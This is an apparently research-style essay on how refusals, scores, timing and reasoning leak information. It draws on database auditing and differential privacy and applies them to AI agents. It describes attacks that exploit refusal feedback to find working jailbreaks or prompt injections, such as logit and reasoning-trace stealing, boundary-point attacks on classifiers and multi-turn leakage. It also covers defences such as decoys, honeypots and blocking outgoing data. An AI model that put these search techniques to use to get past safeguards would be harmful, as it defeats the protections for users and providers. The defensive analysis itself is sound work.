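Such an auditor can consider every set of values that fits the earlier answers. It refuses if the new answer would expose someone under any of them, whether or not those are the real values. After giving a total of 15 for three people, it always refuses to give the maximum, because the values might all be 5 and a maximum of 5 would reveal them. After giving the maximum value among four people, it always refuses to give the maximum among any three of them.

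*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same principle to a single person's secrets, such as their age. Suppose no answer may lead the person asking to assign a probability of more than 15% to the true age. The system should reject a query if any possible age would break this limit if it were the true one. If the system checked only the actual age, and only one age could break the limit, a rejection would reveal that age.

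Predictable refusals don't make the answers safe. An auditor that never refuses is simulatable but protects nobody, so a useful auditor also needs a definition of exposure and a way to test for it. Kenthapadi and colleagues provided both for two kinds of query. For queries that ask for a maximum, their auditor guarantees that a user never learns anyone's exact value.

For totals, the auditor uses a stricter definition of privacy based on probability. The definition divides the possible values into small ranges and limits how much the answers can change the user's estimate of the chance that a person's value lies in any given range. The auditor generates many random datasets that fit the earlier answers and checks what the new answer would reveal in each. It refuses if the new answer would violate the limit in too many of them. This guarantee depends on an assumption about how the values are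 distributed, and it doesn't cover a user who knows more than the assumption allows for.

### What predictability costs

Making refusals predictable sometimes requires no change to the auditor. When values can be any numbers and users ask only for totals, whether the answers expose someone's exact value depends on which people are in each group, not on the totals themselves. The ordinary algebraic auditor is therefore already simulatable.

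In other cases, the simulatable auditor has to refuse many harmless queries. In the example with a total of 15, the flawed auditor refuses only when all three values are equal, while the simulatable auditor always refuses, so almost all of its refusals withhold an answer that would have exposed nobody. When a user asks for the maximum of three people out of four, three-quarters of its refusals are likewise unnecessary.

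The problem is worse for yes-or-no data, because the total for any group might equal the number of people in it, which would reveal that all of them are a yes. An auditor that refused every query whose answer would expose someone under some possible set of values would therefore refuse them all. Shmatikov observes that this seems to be a reason for the auditor to consult the real values, but doing so is what makes refusals leak information. The cautious test of Kleinberg and colleagues has this weakness because it needs to know which people have opposite values.

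Under a probabilistic definition, an auditor can answer a query that would be dangerous only in very unlikely cases, at a small risk that one of those cases is real.

### Users who pool their answers

An auditor that keeps a separate history for each user can't protect against users who work together. If only one professor is a woman, one user can ask for the total salary of all the professors and another can ask for the total for the men. Neither can work out her salary alone, but together they can find it by subtracting the second total from the first. One person with two accounts can do the same.

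Keeping a single query history for all users prevents this, but then the answers given to one user limit what the others can safely be told. Once anybody has received the total for all the professors, nobody can have the total for the men. A malicious user could ask for statistics that prevent the database from answering more useful queries. Even without malicious users, a popular database would refuse more and more queries as its history grew.

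With a shared history, users can also no longer predict every refusal, because they can't see what other people have asked. A refusal may reveal that someone else has asked about a similar group. But it can't expose a value in the database if the auditor keeps the data safe even from someone who has seen the entire shared history, because the auditor's decisions depend only on that history.

Neither approach accounts for what users learn elsewhere. The steel company in the donor example did not need an accomplice because it already knew the size of its own gift.

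### Which of an agent's refusals leak?

The theory applies most directly to an agent that protects stored information. Suppose an assistant answers colleagues' questions about a manager's mailbox, but has instructions to keep merger talks confidential. If a colleague asks whether the mailbox has emails about a merger with a particular company, the assistant answers "no" when there are none and refuses when there are some. Anyone who knows this can infer from a refusal that the emails exist.

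A simulatable assistant would refuse all questions about mergers, even when there is no merger to hide. The safest way to do this is to decide whether to refuse from the question alone, before opening the mailbox. Colleagues then lose some harmless answers, as database users do.

Full online auditing would be much harder for such an assistant, because it would have to work out what each reply revealed in combination with all the earlier ones. A database auditor can represent its answers as equations, and even then the check can be infeasible for yes-or-no data. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for conversations in ordinary language. An assistant that kept a separate history for each colleague would also be vulnerable to colleagues who shared its replies with each other, just as an AI provider that judges each account separately is vulnerable to an attacker with several accounts.

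Jailbreaks and prompt injections are a different problem, because the attacker wants to know which prompt will work. A refusal doesn't help with that if the attacker could have predicted it, as with a ban on emailing strangers or a published $500 payment limit that software outside the model enforces.

A refusal by a hidden classifier, a filter that judges whether a prompt looks malicious, does carry information, because each result shows the attacker which side of the classifier's decision boundary a prompt falls on. That boundary is the secret, whereas a database auditor's rule can be public because the secret is in the data.

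Simulatable auditing therefore can't fix this leak. To make the refusals predictable, the developer would have to give attackers the classifier, or enough information to reproduce its decisions. The refusals would then reveal nothing new, but attackers could search offline for a prompt that passes.

A developer can safely publish a rule if knowing it doesn't help anyone get around it. For example, a payment limit is safe to publish as long as the software counts several small payments towards the same total. Publishing a list of suspicious phrases isn't safe, because an attacker who knows the list can choose other words.

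Statistical agencies have also kept rules secret. Denning and Schlorer describe a rule the US Census Bureau used for economic data, which treats a total as sensitive if n or fewer respondents account for more than k% of it. The values of n and k were usually secret. If n is 1, a company that knows it dominates several totals could narrow down k by comparing its share of each total with whether the bureau withheld it. An attacker who tests prompts against a classifier is in a similar position but knows less. The company can calculate its exact share of a published total, whereas the attacker usually can't see the classifier's suspicion score for a prompt, only whether the prompt passes.

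Developers could try to obscure which prompts the classifier blocks by having the agent refuse some acceptable prompts at random. Suppose half of an attacker's prompts would pass the classifier, and the agent randomly refuses one in five of those. Each result then gives the attacker about 0.61 bits of information about whether the prompt passes, compared with one bit without the random refusals. The attacker still knows that any prompt the agent accepts has passed the classifier. If the agent makes a new random choice each time, the attacker can also resend a refused prompt, and after three refusals the odds are 125 to 1 that the classifier is blocking it.

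The agent could instead make one random choice for each exact wording and always repeat it. Resending the same prompt would then reveal nothing new, and an attacker who changed a word to get a new random choice might also change the classifier's decision. The attacker's results would be harder to interpret, but they would still depend on the boundary between requests the classifier allows and those it refuses. Researchers can still get useful totals from a database that adds noise to its answers, but an agent that randomly refuses a fifth of acceptable requests fails the users who made them.

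## Can noise or a fixed query budget give a guarantee?

A query auditor either answers a query exactly or refuses it. A database can instead add a small error to every answer, and in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how large the errors must be to protect privacy.

Suppose each of n people has a secret yes or no. A user can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and every answer is off by at most E. If the user asks about every possible group and writes down any list of yeses and noes whose counts are all within E of the answers, the list is wrong about at most 4E people. The people who have a yes but appear on the list as a no form one of the groups the user asked about. The true count for that group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both are within E of the answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same holds for people with the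 opposite error. In a database of 10,000 people with answers accurate to within 100, the user gets at least 96% of the secrets right.

Nobody could ask about all 2^n groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are much smaller than √n, the number of queries a user needs grows only slightly faster than n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the database. A database must therefore add noise of at least roughly √n or stop answering after a limited number of such queries.

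The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 statistics with a swapping process whose details it kept secret. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, the bureau's scientists later tried this kind of attack on some of the 2010 data and succeeded far more often than they had expected. For 2020 the bureau switched to differential privacy, which doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

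### Adding up the privacy loss

Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S).

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1. For a count, a database can achieve this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average, whether the database holds a hundred people or a million.

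The definition also limits guessing. If an attacker knows everybody else's record and could guess the remaining one blind with probability p0, then after seeing the output

success ≤ e^ε · p0.

This resembles the counting bound m^q · p0, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. A long answer is safe if no single record affects it much.

Privacy losses accumulate across queries. The simplest composition rule adds their ε values, and it holds even if the user chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A larger share makes one part more accurate but leaves less for the others.

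Addition is pessimistic, because the noise in different answers partly cancels out. The advanced composition rule takes advantage of this by allowing a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the definition. For k queries,

ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

With 100 queries at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10. If δ is one in a million, the advanced rule gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. (With fewer than 35 such queries, simple addition gives the lower total.)

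Both totals give weak protection. A loss of 10 allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 22,000, and a loss of 6.3 allows a factor of up to about 550. Keeping the total at 1 over 100 queries would require an average error of 100 per count under simple addition, or about 54 under the advanced rule. Errors that large are tolerable in a database of a million people, but they would make counts from a database of 200 people useless.

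### Answers that cost almost nothing

Some answers use up very little of the budget. Suppose users only want to know whether a count is above some threshold, and it almost never is. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, analyse a method for this case. The database adds noise to the threshold once, adds fresh noise to each count, and reports only "above" or "below". It stops after c "above" answers. For a run of "below" answers of any length,

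P(all below, given D) ≤ e^(ε₁) · P(all below, given D′),

where ε₁ is the share of the budget spent on the threshold.

Changing one record moves each count by at most one. Raising the threshold by one would offset all of those changes at once, and the noise in the threshold hides a shift of that size. The privacy loss is therefore the same for ten "below" answers as for a million. This argument applies only to "below" answers, so the noise in the individual counts has to protect the "above" answers, and that noise grows with c.

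For example, with c = 1 and a total ε of 1, the database can answer a million queries with at least a 95% chance of no false "above", provided that every true count is at least 75 below the threshold. If it released a million noisy counts instead, the average error would have to be about 5,400, even under the advanced rule.

The method is easy to get wrong. Of the five earlier versions that Lyu and colleagues examined, only one was as private as its designers intended, and three gave no guarantee for any value of ε. One of those three revealed the noisy count along with each "above", and the other two did not limit the number of "above" answers. An earlier paper that identified some of these mistakes also contained a faulty proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof for queries fixed in advance.

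An agent whose failures all look alike also gives out long runs of cheap answers, and the blind-search bound, q · p0, limits an attacker who sees only those. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a version of this limit that allows for a few informative answers. Their SparseValidate algorithm answers yes or no and stops after m queries or B yeses. If any query fixed in advance would get a yes with probability at most β, a query chosen adaptively gets one with probability at most about

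m^B · β.

There are 499,501 possible histories of 999 answers with at most two yeses, compared with 2^999 if any number of yeses could occur. When β is one in a billion, the chance of a yes on the thousandth query is at most 0.05%. When β is one in 1,000, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues can make β tiny because a yes in their setting indicates a statistical fluke, and flukes become exponentially rarer as the dataset grows. A developer has no comparable way to reduce the best blind prompt's chance of success against an agent to one in a billion.

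### Tuning to a hidden test set

The solved problem most similar to prompt tuning is overfitting in machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit predictions for examples whose correct labels the organiser keeps secret, see a score, revise and submit again. The organiser worries that a score will improve because the submission fits the quirks of those particular examples, rather than because it would do better on new ones.

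*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that a single score of unlimited precision could encode every label. Ordinary rounding doesn't prevent overfitting, though. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) considers a competitor who submits k random guesses at n yes-or-no labels, then combines the better-than-average ones by majority vote. The combined submission scores above its true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 400 guesses at 4,000 labels would produce a score of about 57%, though the submission would still be right only half the time on new examples. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so one round of adapting is enough to cause this overfitting. If the competitor had fixed all k submissions beforehand, the largest gap between score and true accuracy would have grown only in proportion to √(log k / n).

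Honest analysts can mislead themselves the same way. Dwork and colleagues generated data with 10,000 random attributes and coin-toss labels. They then imitated a common routine in which an analyst checks which attributes look useful on a hidden "holdout" set and builds a classifier from them. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though no classifier could be expected to score better than 50% on new data.

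Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares each result on the analyst's own data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it simply returns the analyst's figure. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with noise and deducts one from a budget of B. This is the sparse vector technique applied to overfitting. For m queries, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β, if the holdout set has at least

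n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) · min(B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

examples, up to a constant factor. The number of queries m appears only inside a logarithm, so it can be exponentially large. The number of times the analyst overfits is what uses up the data.

That constant factor is so large that, for 1,000 queries, ten of which overfit, an error of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the published theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, but the theorem doesn't explain why it worked with so little data.

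Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and adds no noise. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score after k submissions is at most proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The proof works by counting the possible histories of reported scores. With a margin of ten percentage points, the reported score can improve only about ten times, so a list of when it improved and to what describes the whole history. For 1,000 submissions, that list takes fewer than 200 bits. If the organiser instead reported every score to the nearest ten points, describing the history would take about 3,500 bits.

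This does competitors little harm. When Blum and Hardt recalculated the scores for a real contest with 1,785 usable submissions, the rankings hardly changed. But the guarantee assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone had 100 accounts, the organiser could need about 100 times as much data.

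The Ladder keeps scores accurate, which is a problem for an agent's developer because accurate scores are what an attacker wants. Competitors learn when they have really improved, and an attacker would likewise learn when a new prompt clearly works better than the last. If the attacker were rehearsing on a copy of the agent, the Ladder could even help by filtering out improvements that were only luck. Overfitting also doesn't matter to an attacker with a single target, since a prompt that works only because of that agent's quirks still works.

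### How many adaptive questions are too many?

Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid giving a fresh, accurate answer to every query. A system that has to do so eventually fails.

Suppose a system holds a random sample of n people and must estimate what share of the population has whatever property the analyst names. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the sample averages remain accurate for a number of questions exponential in n. When each question can depend on earlier answers, *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can remain accurate for slightly more than n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n². An efficient differentially private algorithm can answer nearly that many accurately,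 so the limit cannot be lowered much further.

Both results assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. If each person's record is long enough, the limits hold even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

In the proofs, an analyst can work out who is in the sample because the system's answers are accurate. Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies one person for roughly every n² questions and excludes that person from later questions. Once only a few unidentified people remain, they no longer represent the population, and the analyst can easily find a question that the system gets wrong. Steinke and Ullman conclude that strong privacy is possible up to a sharp threshold of about n² questions, beyond which any efficient system that stays accurate reveals nearly everything it holds.

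These are worst cases, in which the analyst already knows the population and tries to break the system. They still show how much an analyst can gain by adapting queries when the hidden data stays the same and every answer has to be right.

### Rationing what a language model reveals

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar budget directly to language models. Its attacker asks questions that look harmless and combines the answers, much as a database user combines totals. In tests with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, this leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreak method. Safety filters flagged at most 0.34 exchanges per attack, out of about six. The attacker models were small and are now old, but the method didn't need the victim model to give a forbidden answer.

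To measure the leak, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief in each forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = Σ p_after · log(p_after / p_before).

Multiplying by the final belief makes the measure reflect how confident the attacker ends up. With base-2 logarithms, a ninefold rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits, while one from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as 0.03.

A system provides information censorship if the expected leakage over k queries stays below ε, whichever queries the attacker sends and whatever they believed beforehand, within an assumed range of beliefs. If each reply leaks at most ε by itself, k replies together leak at most

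k · ε + a term for how the replies depend on one another.

That last term can account for the entire leak. Suppose one reply gives a random string of bits, and another gives a secret string with its bits flipped wherever the random string has a 1. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal all of it. Differential privacy needs no such term, because its definition limits what each answer reveals regardless of what the attacker already knows. The theorem also covers only queries fixed in advance, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses queries based on earlier replies.

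Glukhov and colleagues propose to enforce the limit by randomised response. The system returns the model's real reply with probability t and a safe one, such as a blank, otherwise. If the worst possible query leaks L on average, then

t = min(ε/L, 1)

keeps the leakage of each reply within ε. A blank reveals nothing, because the system chooses it without regard to the content of the reply.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if blanks are worthless, expected usefulness to honest users falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose the worst query leaks two bits and the developer allows one bit in total over 100 queries. Even if the dependence term is zero, t is 0.5%, and the system withholds 199 of every 200 replies. An attacker who sends the worst query 100 times still has a 39% chance of getting the real reply at least once. The guarantee limits the average leak, so it allows a complete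 leak if that leak is rare enough.

They also prove a trade-off for every system that meets their definition, however it works. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three amounts from a reply: ε, whatever the user wants to know that the forbidden answer wouldn't settle, and whatever the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers. A chemistry student whose question overlaps heavily with a weapon-maker's therefore can't learn much more than the weapon-maker does. To use any of these formulas, a developer would need to know L, the worst leak over all possible prompts, which nobody can calculate for a real model.

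### When a single action is the damage

Glukhov and colleagues leave jailbreaks and prompt injections out of their guarantee, because those attacks either succeed or fail. Differential privacy works because each record has little effect on each answer, so harm builds up gradually and a budget can stop it in time. When an agent forwards a mailbox to a stranger, the harm happens all at once. If a developer shut the agent down after one "above" answer, the attack would already have worked.

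Randomising the agent's actions has the same drawbacks as refusing at random: the attacker can try again, and honest users' errands go undone.

With a fixed query budget, the blind-search bound gives a guarantee in theory, but the guarantee depends on p0. Testing known prompts can't put an upper limit on p0, and nobody chooses its value, whereas the designer of a private database knows ε because they choose the noise.

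Differential privacy doesn't suit secrets in an agent's instructions well either. A password is a single record, so the agent would have to behave almost identically whatever the password was, and the developer would gain little by giving it to the agent.

The guarantee does carry over when the secret is spread across many people's records and the agent needs only statistics about them. A hospital could put differentially private software between the agent and its database. Dwork and colleagues note that anything computed from differentially private answers is also differentially private, so the agent couldn't reveal more about a patient's record than the budget allows, even if an attacker controlled it completely. NIST says that large companies already use differential privacy, but a lack of standards can make it hard to use effectively. The attacker could still use up the budget and leave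 none for the hospital's researchers, and the software wouldn't protect the agent's email account.

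## Does showing the attacker less help?

Query budgets and added noise guarantee little for an agent whose first wrong action does the damage. A developer can still slow the attacker's search by revealing less about each result. This output coarsening ranges from dropping some numbers from a reply to replacing a refusal with a lie. Honest users get the same reduced output, so each reduction also makes the agent less useful to them.

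### Removing the scores

Developers of image classifiers were the first to try showing attackers less. A classifier usually gives a confidence score for every possible label, and an attacker can use the scores to tell whether a small change to an image brings the classifier closer to mislabeling it. If the classifier returns only the highest-scoring label, most small changes appear to have no effect.

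In 2018, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues measured how much it helps to hide a classifier's scores from an attacker. They tried to make the classifier give each image a wrong label that they had chosen. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when they could see scores. When they could see only labels, it took far more queries but still succeeded 90% of the time. Later label-only attacks needed far fewer queries.

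Hiding scores did even less to protect the privacy of training data. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data, so an attacker can use the scores to guess whether a particular person's record was included. Some defences hid or blurred the scores, but in 2021 Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that attacks using only labels worked about as well as those using scores, although they needed more queries per record.

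In 2024, language model providers restricted the scores their models returned, to stop people copying the models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal representation for less than $1,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

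Three experiments give query counts with and without scores:

| Attacker's goal | Queries with scores | Queries without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an image classifier return a chosen label (2018) | 11,550 | 2.7 million | 230-fold |
| Recover one of a language model's internal scores (2024) | 0.25 | 3.7 | 15-fold |
| Extract a system prompt, unlearned text or a harmful reply (2025) | About 100 | About 1,000 | 10-fold |

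The middle row gives the best attack of each kind that Carlini and colleagues found. The last row gives Kaneko and Baldwin's round figures and is the only row about prompts. A tenfold increase in queries matters if each one costs the attacker something, but a script can send a thousand as easily as a hundred.

Removing the scores also doesn't remove all graded feedback. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that text-only replies can still give an attacker a usable signal of the attack's progress.

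Honest developers use token probabilities to notice when a model is unsure of an answer and should pass it to a person. Finlayson and colleagues point out that outsiders can also use a model's scores to check whether its provider has changed it, or to identify which model produced an output. The 2024 attack also relied on a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues note that developers use this setting to keep output within a required format, among other things. They suggest letting each query use either token probabilities or this setting, but not both, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive and preserve most of the legitimate uses.

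### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning can be more useful to an attacker than its scores, because it may explicitly identify which part of a request led to the refusal. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attackers who could read the reasoning needed a few dozen queries instead of a thousand.

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation as reasons, but doesn't mention jailbreaks. Monitoring works only if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users the unfiltered reasoning.

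AI companies now commonly show a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full version. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and Claude's hidden reasoning is about five times as long as its summary. The researchers still recovered hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a summary of the model's reasoning may reveal a lot. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that answers and summaries were enough to train another model to reason better. But that attack is for copying the model's abilities, whereas an attacker looking for a working prompt wants to know why the last one failed. Kaneko and Baldwin compared full reasoning with none, so their thirtyfold difference is probably an upper estimate of what a provider gains by showing summaries instead of full reasoning.

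The harm to developers is better documented. When Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers, users complained in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes one who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues". Google's staff agreed that the summaries lacked the depth people needed for debugging. They also suggested in the thread that raw reasoning may become a critical requirement as models make more of their tool calls while reasoning. Developers of agents need the reasoning more than developers of chatbots do, because a mistake in the middle of a long task may not show in the final answer.

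A provider could give the full reasoning only to customers it has vetted, or only to accounts that developers are using to test with made-up data. An attacker who obtained such an account would still see the full reasoning.

### One plain refusal

Refusals written in free text vary in how much they reveal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, doesn't sort replies into refusals and compliance, because many contain both. A reply may open with a refusal, offer a safer alternative and still include something that helps with the harmful request. An attacker can rank such replies by how much they give away, unless the agent always refuses with the same sentence.

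In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that even plain refusals help an automated attacker improve. Among a sample of attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% succeeded at the first step, 36% by the third and 100% by the fifth. The rise to 100% isn't evidence of improvement, because the sample contains only successful attacks. But the later prompts were apparently better, because 64% of the successes came in the last two steps. If every step had had the same small chance of success, the successes would have been spread evenly. The prompts might have improved without the refusals too, since the attack tool rewrites its prompt each time, and the study had no comparison group that didn't see refusals.

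With a standard refusal message, an attacker can still tell whether each query was refused. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that limiting attackers to this one bit of feedback blocks most earlier automated attacks, but that a new attack beat a strong classifier after about 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans.

As with error messages in cryptography, identical wording isn't enough if delays or activity logs still differ.

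When a provider hides why it blocked a request, honest users lose the explanation too. Someone whose harmless request triggers the filter can't tell whether to reword it, whether the topic is off limits or whether the service is broken, and has nothing specific to dispute in an appeal. The provider could record the real reason and disclose it only when a person reviews the appeal. Most honest users would seldom need to appeal, while an attacker would have to file a separate appeal for each explanation.

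An agent can still explain a refusal that an attacker could have predicted, such as one based on a published payment limit. Vagueness is worth its drawbacks only when the reason would reveal something about a hidden filter or private data.

### Holding results back

A reply's timing can also reveal how the system handled a prompt. The simplest remedy is to release every reply after the same delay, but then every user waits as long as the slowest task takes.

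In 2009, the computer scientists Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth proposed a compromise for cryptographic systems. The system releases its results only at a few fixed times, so that each one falls into a "bucket" with others that took roughly as long. They proved that n measurements with b buckets leak at most

b · log₂(n + 1) bits

about the secret key. With five buckets, a million measurements leak at most 100 bits, a small part of a 2,048-bit RSA key. The ordinary counting bound would allow 2.3 million.

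The bound is so much lower because the system disguises each message with a fresh random number before decrypting it. The attacker therefore doesn't control what the system processes, and the order of the measurements carries no information. Only the number of results in each bucket matters. Each of the b totals can take at most n + 1 values, so there are at most (n + 1)^b possible sets of totals, and the bound is the logarithm of that number.

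An agent can't disguise a prompt this way, because it has to read the words the attacker chose. Buckets still limit what each delay reveals, but the leakage can grow in proportion to the number of queries. Suppose an agent's tasks take up to ten minutes, and it releases results only after ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes. The delay then reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per query. But a user whose result is ready after 61 seconds waits almost nine minutes longer. The agent also can't show its reply word by word as it writes.

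Partly hiding a signal can still leave some information exposed. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study of 28 language models in which an eavesdropper inferred the topics of encrypted conversations from the timing and size of packets. The researchers tried padding the packets, sending words in batches and injecting extra packets. Each defense made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. A network eavesdropper is in a different position from someone querying an agent, but both can learn from delays that vary with the content.

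A developer can also bundle results, such as by reporting each day's outcomes that evening. The attacker can then change tactics only once a day, but can still send many prompts in between. Bundling helps more when the best next query depends on the last answer. In the earlier example of a code hidden in one of 16 drawers, bundling all the answers raises the number of queries needed from two to 17. But if the attacker is looking for a number from 1 to 1,024, bundling may make no difference, because ten questions about its binary digits are enough and the attacker can write them all beforehand. In the leaderboard attack that Blum and Hardt described, competitors needed to adapt only once.

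Short delays do little to slow an attacker. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) slows a language model's replies to make attacks use more resources, but at 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per interaction, an attacker can complete a thousand interactions in about 25 minutes. Delays of hours would slow the attacker much more. Users wouldn't tolerate them in a conversation, but might accept them from an agent that sorts email overnight.

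### Replies meant to mislead

A defender can make a failed attack look successful instead of hiding the failure. Automated attack tools usually use a second language model to judge each reply and stop when it detects a success, so a convincing fake ends the search early. Zhao and colleagues exploit this by replacing refusals with decoys, such as meaningless symbols that the reply presents as encoded instructions.

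The tests used four attack tools on six models. Averaged over the tools and four sets of harmful requests, decoys reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 25% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 19% to 8% on GPT-5 mini. A larger test, with 3,817 requests to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, comes closer to isolating the effect of the decoys. One tool that attacks over several messages succeeded 88.7% of the time against the undefended model. A filter that simply refused suspicious requests reduced this only to 86.6%, and adding decoys reduced it to 29.7%.

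Zhao and colleagues don't make clear how they counted successes. They say they used the attack tools' own reports, but the decoys work by making those tools report false successes, so some further check must have separated the real ones.

Li and colleagues' system draws attackers into long conversations with vague and misleading replies. They report average attack success rates of 6% to 14% on four models, the newest from 2024, and a 69% average reduction compared with other defences. Their results for each type of attack imply a smaller advantage over the best alternative. On GPT-4, six of 100 attacks succeeded against the misleading system and eight against the best of four ordinary defences, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was wider on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where ten attacks succeeded compared with 25.

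*Snare* (2026) describes how to build the trap into the model through extra training. An automated search for text to add to a harmful prompt then either ends at a harmless reply or produces text that the defender can trace. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the tracing works only for attacks that add such text.

All of this assumes that the attacker believes the decoy, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test attackers who expected one. Evidence from honeypots, decoy computers that security teams run to attract intruders, suggests that a warning makes a large difference. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking tool identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19% when they didn't.

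An attacker who can recognise a decoy learns as much from it as from a refusal. If they can't recognise it on sight, they have to check it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works, and the system answers every failed prompt with a perfect decoy. The attacker then has to check about 1,000 apparent successes to find a real one. That is a serious obstacle if each check means carrying out a chemical procedure, but not if it means running a short program. It is hardly an obstacle at all if the attacker told an agent to email them, because they can look in their inbox.

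Honeypots can work better when they also move the attacker away from the target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) protected web applications from attacking AI agents. Once their system identified a visitor as an attacker, it sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the attacker, broke into 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and five with it. A working attack on the copy doesn't harm the original, so the defence doesn't depend entirely on fooling the attacker. Roh and colleagues' comparison with undefended applications is unusual. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare deception with an otherwise identical system that doesn't deceive.

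An AI agent could send a suspected attacker's requests to a copy of itself with an invented mailbox and no connection to the outside world. If the suspicion was wrong, though, a real user would believe the agent had booked a flight or paid a bill when it hadn't.

The published tests provide little evidence about legitimate users whose questions look suspicious. Zhao and colleagues found that their decoys had no effect on scores in a test of instruction following, but that test contains ordinary requests, which a model has little reason to refuse. Li and colleagues report good helpfulness scores on 100 harmless conversations, but their main results don't include scores for the same models without the defence. Zhao and colleagues' system replaces every refusal with a decoy, so a nurse whose question about overdoses sounded suspicious would get convincing nonsense. After a plain refusal, the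 nurse would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

### When the action is the feedback

An outsider who plants instructions in an email sees only what leaves the user's system. If the agent forwards the user's mailbox to them, that message is both the harm and the evidence that their wording worked. Software that stops the agent from contacting strangers prevents both. Other ways of limiting what the attacker sees are useful only if the attacker was learning from the output, but this one prevents harm even if the first attempt would have succeeded.

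Harmless effects can also give the outsider feedback. If the agent loads a picture from the outsider's website, the outsider learns that the agent opened the message, so a later failure must have had another cause. Blocking such signals makes all failures look alike again, and it has little downside if the agent doesn't need to load pictures from strangers' websites.

The restriction has to cover every way the agent can send data out, including web requests, shared documents and calendar invitations. A list of approved destinations isn't enough if the attacker can read what arrives at one of them, such as a public forum. Asking the user to approve each new recipient works only if the user reads the requests. If the user approves them out of habit, the attacker can again do harm and see which attempts succeed.

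An attack can still do damage inside the user's system, such as deleting files, when outgoing messages are blocked. Blocking them only makes the attack harder to improve, because the attacker can't see whether it worked.

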